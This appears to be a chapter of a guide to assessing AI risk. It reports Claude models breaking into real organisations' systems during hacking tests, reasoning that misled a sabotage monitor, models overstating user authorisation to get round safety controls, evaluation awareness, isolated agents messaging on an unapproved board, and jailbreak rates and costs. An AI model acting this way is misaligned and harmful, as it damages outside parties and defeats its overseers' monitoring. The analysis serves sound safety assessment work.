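Some evidence comes from outside invented scenarios. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, choosing those in which it thought a model could have reached the internet.

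Anthropic limited that search to where it believed there was a risk, so it missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. It came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Anthropic reported in September that Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better coverage, but Claude was reviewing closely related models and could share their blind spots.

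All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

| Model | What it did | How it described the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database | A simulated internet |
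| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's systems and downloaded files | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company's systems. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded and changed user records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

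In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements. It now attributes the three incidents it studied in depth to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

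The change came partly from *resampling*, in which researchers edit what a model has seen and rerun it from some point in the transcript. This is probably the closest thing to an experiment on intent, because researchers can change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes.

Opus 4.7 attacked the real company because it assumed it was allowed to, and it almost never checked. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice forbidding unauthorised access cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases were limited to reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

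Mythos 5 is more worrying. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns, as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

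A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This matters for the power supplier, whose agent might get its safety rules at the start of a task that lasts all day.

The internal research model stopped on its own, but in reruns from the point at which it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would still be going after 500 actions would be 0.945⁵⁰, or about 6%. If its decisions were closely linked, so that a run that didn't stop early would never stop, the chance could be close to 95%. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

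None of the models pursued anything beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. This suggests they were overzealous in pursuing a task rather than following a stable goal of their own. Anthropic calls the incidents severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for assessing the damage, because an outside company loses its data either way.

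Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts does not show that such behaviour is extremely rare, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to harm an outsider. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

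### Reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* is the easiest evidence to read, and it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but it can also mislead. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model clearly reasoned that incoming evidence pointed to the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

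Mythos 5's repeated statements in its reasoning that everything was simulated also misled an automated monitor, which Anthropic was testing to review transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when it was removed. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it caused.

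Researchers can also question a model partway through a transcript. When they asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the question as private. This difference is a reason to doubt the model's answers, since an honest report shouldn't depend on who will read it.

Other tools try to avoid relying on the model's statements by examining the numerical activity inside it. One translates this activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in its reasoning, but for 44 of them the tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The model may have registered something it didn't write down. However, the tool's descriptions can also contain fabrications, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

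Written reasoning may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how advances in AI could make models harder to audit, monitor and investigate. These problems could arise together, and assessors would then have no independent check on any one of them.

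### Records of real use

Monitoring an AI system in real use avoids the artificiality of tests. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In all of these cases, the model was trying to complete the user's task.

That is useful evidence, particularly about motive, but 0.01% of ten million responses is still 1,000. The figure also counts only what the monitors noticed, and Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed its most serious incident. Staff inside an AI company use a model differently from the public. Records of use also can't inform the first decision to use a model, because they don't exist yet.

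There is no agreed formula for turning this evidence into a verdict. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, but described Anthropic's marginal judgements about risk categories as ultimately "a function of vibes". This seems a little harsh, given how much Anthropic measures, but readers can't see what result would have changed the rating.

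### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The AI Security Institute reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such a test could mean that the model behaves well everywhere, or only when it thinks someone is checking.

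Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real uses, its rate there will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10%, or about 9.6%, which is seven times the measured rate.

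An unconvincing test can also overstate how often a model would do harm. Models in Anthropic's hacking exercise did severe harm only when they described the situation as fake in their reasoning, so a more convincing test might have produced lower rates. Whether suspicion makes harm more or less likely may depend on what the model suspects. A model that suspects someone is grading its ethics has a reason to be careful, whereas one that takes the whole world for a simulation may conclude that nobody can get hurt.

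An assessor therefore needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic hasn't provided this. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model was treating an audit as a test and letting this affect its choices. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% isn't comparable with the institute's 96%, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

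Testers can estimate how a model's suspicion affects its behaviour by making the same scenario more or less realistic, as Anthropic did when it edited the Mythos 5 transcript. If the model behaves the same way as its suspicion rises and falls, the result deserves more trust. Testers can't simply compare the 96% of cases with the other 4%, because the scenarios that didn't arouse suspicion may differ in other ways.

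### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If people then use the model ten million times, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't rule out anything up to 30,000. To bring the limit down to one failure in ten million uses, the tester would need about 30 million clean runs.

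If Mythos 5.1's 0% result for sandbox escapes came from 150 runs, the number Anthropic used in the hacking exercise, the true rate under those conditions could still be as high as 2%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. The tester then has only 20 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

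The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model faces an impossible task and has access to outside systems in one use out of 10,000, and that it acts harmfully in 30% of those cases and never otherwise. Ten million uses would produce about 300 harmful acts, but 1,000 tests drawn at random from ordinary use would have only about a 3% chance of revealing even one.

A tester can estimate the risk better by deliberately creating the rare situation, measuring how often the system acts harmfully in it (30% of the time, for example), and multiplying that rate by how often the situation occurs in real use. Anthropic's new scenarios measure the rate of harmful action for one kind of situation. How often that situation occurs has to come from records of use, and Anthropic says it doesn't know this figure.

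## Finding the weaknesses a threat could exploit

A capable attacker, or an AI agent that has started to misbehave, still has to get past defenses. Assessors look for weaknesses in the AI system's safeguards, in the technical systems under attack, and in the institutions whose staff have to notice and stop the attack. For example, a criminal who wants to black out the power supplier's customers has to get a model to help, find a way through the network, and finish before anyone intervenes.

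### Testing a model's safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block such requests or the answers to them, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. To find out how well these safeguards work, testers called red teamers pose as attackers and try to get harmful help. A successful attempt is called a *break*, or jailbreak.

Gray Swan includes such tests in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The company runs public competitions with prizes for breaking anonymous models, then tests 54 models with the attacks people discover there. It keeps the test requests private so they stay out of training data. The tracker reports the "chance of a break within one attempt". An attack can be a single message or take several turns of conversation.

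| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, just as a model's does in capability tests. If each attempt to break GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards has an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one break passes 50% at 24 attempts and reaches 77% at 50. For Gemini 4 Neon, it passes 50% at 11 attempts. Halving the break rate only about doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs.

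Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which suggests that one-attempt figures are a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. Skill also matters a great deal. In one set of Gray Swan's competition figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke models 157,308 times, an average success rate of 2.8% per attempt. But only 1,179 of them ever broke a model, averaging 133 breaks each, so the 2.8% figure doesn't describe either the successful or the unsuccessful participants well.

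Monitoring can limit how many times an attacker gets to try. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being noticed by the developer, who then closes the account, an attacker with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt has about a 23% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With five accounts the chance rises to 73%, so the assessor also needs to know how easily a banned user can come back.

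Some testers prefer to measure how much money or time it takes to break a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, well within the $1,000 budget of a hobbyist on RAND's scale. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testers' efforts, though they might not withstand a greater effort. Costs are easier to use in a threat model than percentages, because the assessor can compare them with what an actor can afford.

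A model's safeguards can also be stronger for some subjects than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The power supplier's assessor therefore can't rely on a good result for biological misuse. The speaker also attributed improvements in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models, so the next model won't necessarily be safer.

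A score can go out of date even when no new model is released. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports scores that change from one day to the next, which is evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. Assessors should date each test and repeat it. They should also check that a filter is switched on for every customer, since a test of the public product won't reveal accounts that bypass the filter.

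### When layers fail together

The Federation of American Scientists uses the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering to describe how defences combine. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, the second and third layers add no protection, and 10% get through.

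Layers of defense usually fall between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap in how they fail can make an estimate that assumes independence far too low. Suppose 1% of attackers have something that defeats all three layers at once, such as an administrator's password. The layers otherwise fail independently, and each still fails 10% of the time overall. About 1.1% of attacks now get through, roughly eleven times as many as in the independent case. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference.

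So assessors should test the layers together, or test each layer on the attacks that got past the one before. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the company LatchBio, shows why the second approach is hard. In its tests, an outside filter blocked 40% of tasks before the model could decide, and the model refused another 20%, or a third of the tasks that reached it. That rate may not hold if a thief runs a stolen copy without the filter, because the filter may have removed the most obvious cases. LatchBio treats its estimates of the models' own judgement as preliminary because the filter left so few decisions to study.

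OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection at every stage of a model's life. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and adds safeguards that block misuse when the public gets access. An assessor would want to know what weaknesses these layers share, for example because a monitor is closely related to the model it watches.

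Attackers can also choose which model to use, so they need only one with weak safeguards. A second layer of safeguards on one model helps because an attacker has to get through both layers, but a second company's model gives the attacker another option. In FAR.AI's test, a criminal would have ignored the two models whose safeguards held. Weak safeguards only matter, though, if the model is capable enough for what the attacker wants to do.

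### The flaw that reviewers missed

Assessors judge technical systems by attacking practice copies, as the UK institute did with Zero Energy, and by asking experts to look for flaws. HAWK is a good reason to be careful about assuming a system is safe to rely on just because it has survived years of expert review.

HAWK was a proposed standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check the source of a message or piece of software. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, which could one day break most of the signature schemes in use. They submitted it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

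According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), earlier researchers had proved that a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody had settled whether that was possible. One copy of Claude rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

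The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic announced the result. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so no one's data was at risk.

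Expert review is still useful. NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone relies on them, and researchers had broken candidates late in the process before, including SIKE, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, also fared much better than HAWK. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack remains completely impractical and does not break the full cipher. HAWK shows that "no known flaws" depends on the tools people have used to look for them, so an assessor who sees that phrase should ask when experts last searched and what tools they used.

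Systems in everyday use had the same problem. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so every earlier assessment of those systems was too optimistic. NIST's new post-quantum standards are unaffected.

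Replacing cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. US government deadlines run from 2030 for key parts of the most important systems to 2035 for the whole migration, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Feds* also quotes the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a medical record has to stay private for 20 years and someone copies it today, new encryption next year won't protect that copy. For each system, an assessor should therefore record both how long replacement would take and how long the data must stay secret.

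For ordinary software flaws, the key measure is the time between when attackers can exploit a flaw and when the defender installs the fix. Suppose the power supplier takes 30 days to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, and criminals need 20 days to work out how to exploit it. The supplier is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 2 days, the supplier is exposed for 28 days, nearly three times as long, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before.

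### Institutions that have to notice and respond

The Federation of American Scientists attributes vulnerability to choices made by designers, operators and institutions, so it is the part of the risk that defenders can change most directly. The Federation writes mainly about the military and describes three ways institutions become weaker as they adopt AI.

People lose *control* when they delegate tasks to AI systems that act faster than anyone can question them. They lose *visibility* when nobody can explain how a system reached its output and when it has been tested only in calm, controlled conditions. Operators then trust the system too much or too little. People lose *restraint* when competition rewards whoever adopts a system first, so careful checking seems to mean falling behind.

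The account also applies to the power supplier's own AI agent, which can disconnect districts to keep the grid stable. Here the supplier creates the threat by weakening its oversight, without any attack from outside. The agent starts out making recommendations. Engineers approve nearly all of them, so managers let it act alone, and because it seems to work, they cut the staff who used to check its decisions. If the agent later starts hiding faults to meet a reliability target, nobody is in a position to notice, and it has the access to cause a blackout.

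*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked into other organisations did so from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Faisal reports that before the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The attack required both the agents' skill and a gap in their containment. This fits the Federation's account well, but a few incidents can't show how often weak oversight leads to harm, and the Federation gives no rates.

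Assessors can estimate an institution's chance of catching an attack by breaking the process into steps. In the power supplier's event tree, staff catch 60% of the intruders who reach the control network. That figure might come from a 75% chance that an alarm goes off, a 95% chance that someone reads it in time, and an 85% chance that this person has the authority to act and does so (0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61). Assessors can test the first step with drills, use records of past alarms to help estimate the second, and examine the third by asking who has the authority to disconnect the network at night.

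AI companies can fail at that last step too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A company can test well and still fail to act on a bad result if nobody knows who is responsible for stopping a release.

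AI can lower the detection rate by speeding up an attack. Suppose an intruder needs six hours in the control network to cause an outage, and staff take two hours on average to read an alarm. If we make the common simplifying assumption that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unread after t hours is e^(−t/2). After six hours that is about 5%, which gives the 95% chance above that someone reads the alarm in time. If AI lets the intruder finish in 90 minutes, that chance drops to 53%. Staff would then catch about 34% of intruders, and the yearly chance of a long outage would rise from 0.1% to about 0.17%.

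Past emergencies can also reveal weaknesses. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test of America's systems for monitoring disease. A real emergency shows how officials behave under pressure, which a drill can only imitate. But nobody designed COVID-19's spread to avoid detection, so an assessor should expect a deliberate attack to be harder to spot.

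In a *pre-mortem*, the assessor assumes that the attack has already succeeded and asks which decisions allowed it. People are often more willing to name a colleague's weak spot when explaining an imaginary failure than when reviewing a plan everyone supports. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, applies this method to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

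### Physical bottlenecks

Some attacks also need things that a model can't supply, such as equipment, materials and practical skill. Assessors judge each of these obstacles by how many attackers it stops, how long it delays the rest, and whether attackers can get around it with money or an accomplice.

Laboratory skill is the most disputed case. Many people find it reassuring that a novice can't learn to do experiments from a chatbot. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that defenders risk relying too much on inexperience, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's trial gives some support to both sides. Only about 6% of its novices completed the core tasks, so inexperience is a real obstacle. But they had just eight weeks,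 and the low success rate is less reassuring if many people try or a few keep trying for years. Attackers must also get hold of a laboratory and materials, which defenders can make harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### A moving balance between attack and defence

None of these estimates include the changes defenders will make with AI of their own. Suppose the power supplier uses a model to sort its alarms and cuts the average wait from two hours to 30 minutes. The chance of reading the alarm in time returns to 95%, even against an intruder who needs only 90 minutes, and staff again catch about 60% of intruders. If the supplier also starts installing fixes within a week, its exposure to a new flaw falls from 28 days to 5.

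An assessor who measured the supplier's defences before attackers or defenders adopted AI could be right about today's risk by luck, but badly wrong about the months when only the attackers had it. The non-profit SaferAI holds defences fixed in its numerical risk model. This simplifies the calculation, but the result is conditional on those defences and should be labelled as such.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the kind of attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that many developers use their frameworks to watch for capabilities that could shift the advantage to attackers. In biology, Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers sooner, because better models can spread quickly while defence depends on physical infrastructure that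 people have to build. Their argument is persuasive for stockpiles and ventilation, but less so for tasks that rely heavily on software, such as spotting an unusual pattern of illness.

In cryptography and software, defenders have a clear advantage because they can search their own systems first. Anthropic found HAWK's flaw before anyone depended on HAWK. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone confirms and fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledges that models already find bugs faster than people can process them. Mythos Preview took a week to develop its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If a company's models find 100 real flaws a month and its engineers can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month, and an attacker with a similar model can look for the same flaws. For such a company, the number of engineers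 available to fix flaws may be a better measure of vulnerability than the number of flaws found.

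## Asking experts, forecasters and AI models for probabilities

Tests cannot supply some of the numbers a threat assessment needs. For example, the power supplier's event tree starts with a 20% chance that a criminal group makes a serious attempt in a given year, and testing on a practice network cannot measure that probability. An assessor who lacks good records has to ask people or, more recently, AI models for estimates, and their answers can vary greatly depending on how the assessor asks.

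### From a question to a combined figure

*Structured expert elicitation* is a procedure for collecting judgements without letting confident or senior people dominate. It starts with a question specific enough that two strangers would agree on the answer afterwards. "Will AI cause a disaster at the supplier?" is too vague. "Will a cyberattack in which an AI agent did some of the technical work cut power to at least 100,000 customers for more than three days before the end of 2027?" is much better, although someone still has to judge what the agent did.

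A question can also include a condition. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Comparing the two figures shows how much of the risk the experts attribute to those abilities.

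The IDEA protocol is a common way to run the rest of the procedure. Its name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. Giving the extremes first makes people think about how they might be wrong before they settle on a number.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts compare evidence and check that they understood the question in the same way, but they don't have to agree.
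3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second set of answers with a formula chosen in advance.

In the *Delphi method*, the experts usually don't meet. The organiser sends them each other's answers and written reasons anonymously, and they revise their answers over two or more rounds. This spares them from contradicting their boss in person, but makes misunderstandings harder to clear up. If the answers converge, the experts may have learned from each other or may just have tired of disagreeing, so the organiser should read the reasons as well as the numbers.

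The choice of formula matters most when experts disagree widely. Suppose five experts put the chance of a long power cut at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 20%.

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.01 + 0.1 + 1 + 2 + 20) ÷ 5 | 4.6% |
| Median | The middle answer | 1% |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 20 | 0.5% |

If the most worried expert raises their estimate to 40%, the mean rises to 8.6% and the median doesn't change. If the least worried expert lowers theirs to 0.0001%, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls to 0.2%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts answered.

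The mean is the right choice for an assessor who wants to calculate expected deaths and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. The median limits the effect of one eccentric answer. The geometric mean suits questions where experts' answers differ by multiples, because it treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used it to combine estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical catastrophe, and reported 2.6%. The mean would have been 4.3% and the median 2%. Samotsvety also published the three estimates, so readers can combine them differently.

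### What 272 risk specialists expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to ask 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination and environmental harm to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk got between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held in the autumn of 2025.

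Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something without a price, such as a global loss of privacy. The experts answered once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the mean probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

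| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

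The study doesn't support combining these figures into one probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 catastrophes would happen together or not at all, it would be 10%. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the first two.

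The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. One participant thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic without any single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) therefore misleadingly presented the two figures of about 21% as the chance of something that "could kill millions", because some of that probability may reflect financial losses.

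The drop from 21.5% to 12% isn't an estimate of any particular policy's effect either. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and each expert may have imagined a different set.

### Why published estimates are so far apart

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its risk estimates are lower than those of the Delphi study, while some people at AI companies give much higher ones. The LEAP and Amodei figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported Hubinger's in September 2026.

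| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study (mean) | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | By September 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts (median) | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts (median) | The same | By 2050 | 2% |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | Human extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% |
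| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |

Different definitions seem to explain most of the gap between the Delphi study and LEAP. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the LEAP experts also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Their median was 62% by 2050, about 30 times their figure for the larger catastrophe. They gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is close to the Delphi results. The Delphi experts still look more worried, because a million deaths is a far higher threshold than 50, but they could also count harms other than deaths and financial damage.

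Most of the difference between Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates comes from the periods they cover. If "the next few decades" means 30 years and the risk is constant, a 25% chance works out at about 9% per decade (1 − 0.75^(1/3)). LEAP's 2% by 2050 is about 0.8% per decade, so a gap of more than tenfold remains. Definitions make this gap harder to explain, since extinction should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. However, Amodei may have meant something broader than extinction. Axios reported his figure in 2025 as a "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability of anything from a catastrophe to an apocalypse.

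The formula for combining answers also matters, because the Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so an individual who says 25% is well within the normal range of opinion.

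Selection probably pushes the figures in different directions. Some of the Delphi participants nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a danger tend to think it serious, though they may also understand it better. LEAP draws on a broader group. Its *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Individual estimates are selected differently, because a chief executive's estimate is less newsworthy if it is low, such as 1%.

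People also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The higher figure is the better starting point for someone who is sure of rapid progress, as many people at AI companies are. It works out to about 2% per decade, which still leaves roughly a fivefold gap between the panel and the Anthropic estimates. The remaining gap looks like real disagreement about what very capable AI would do.

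Past accuracy is of limited help in settling that disagreement. *Superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts did, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). This is a good reason to give the rapid-progress figures more weight, but someone can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about its consequences. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025.

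### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks AI models such questions every week. It uses the four highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capability index, with at most one from each family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). AIRO then publishes the median.

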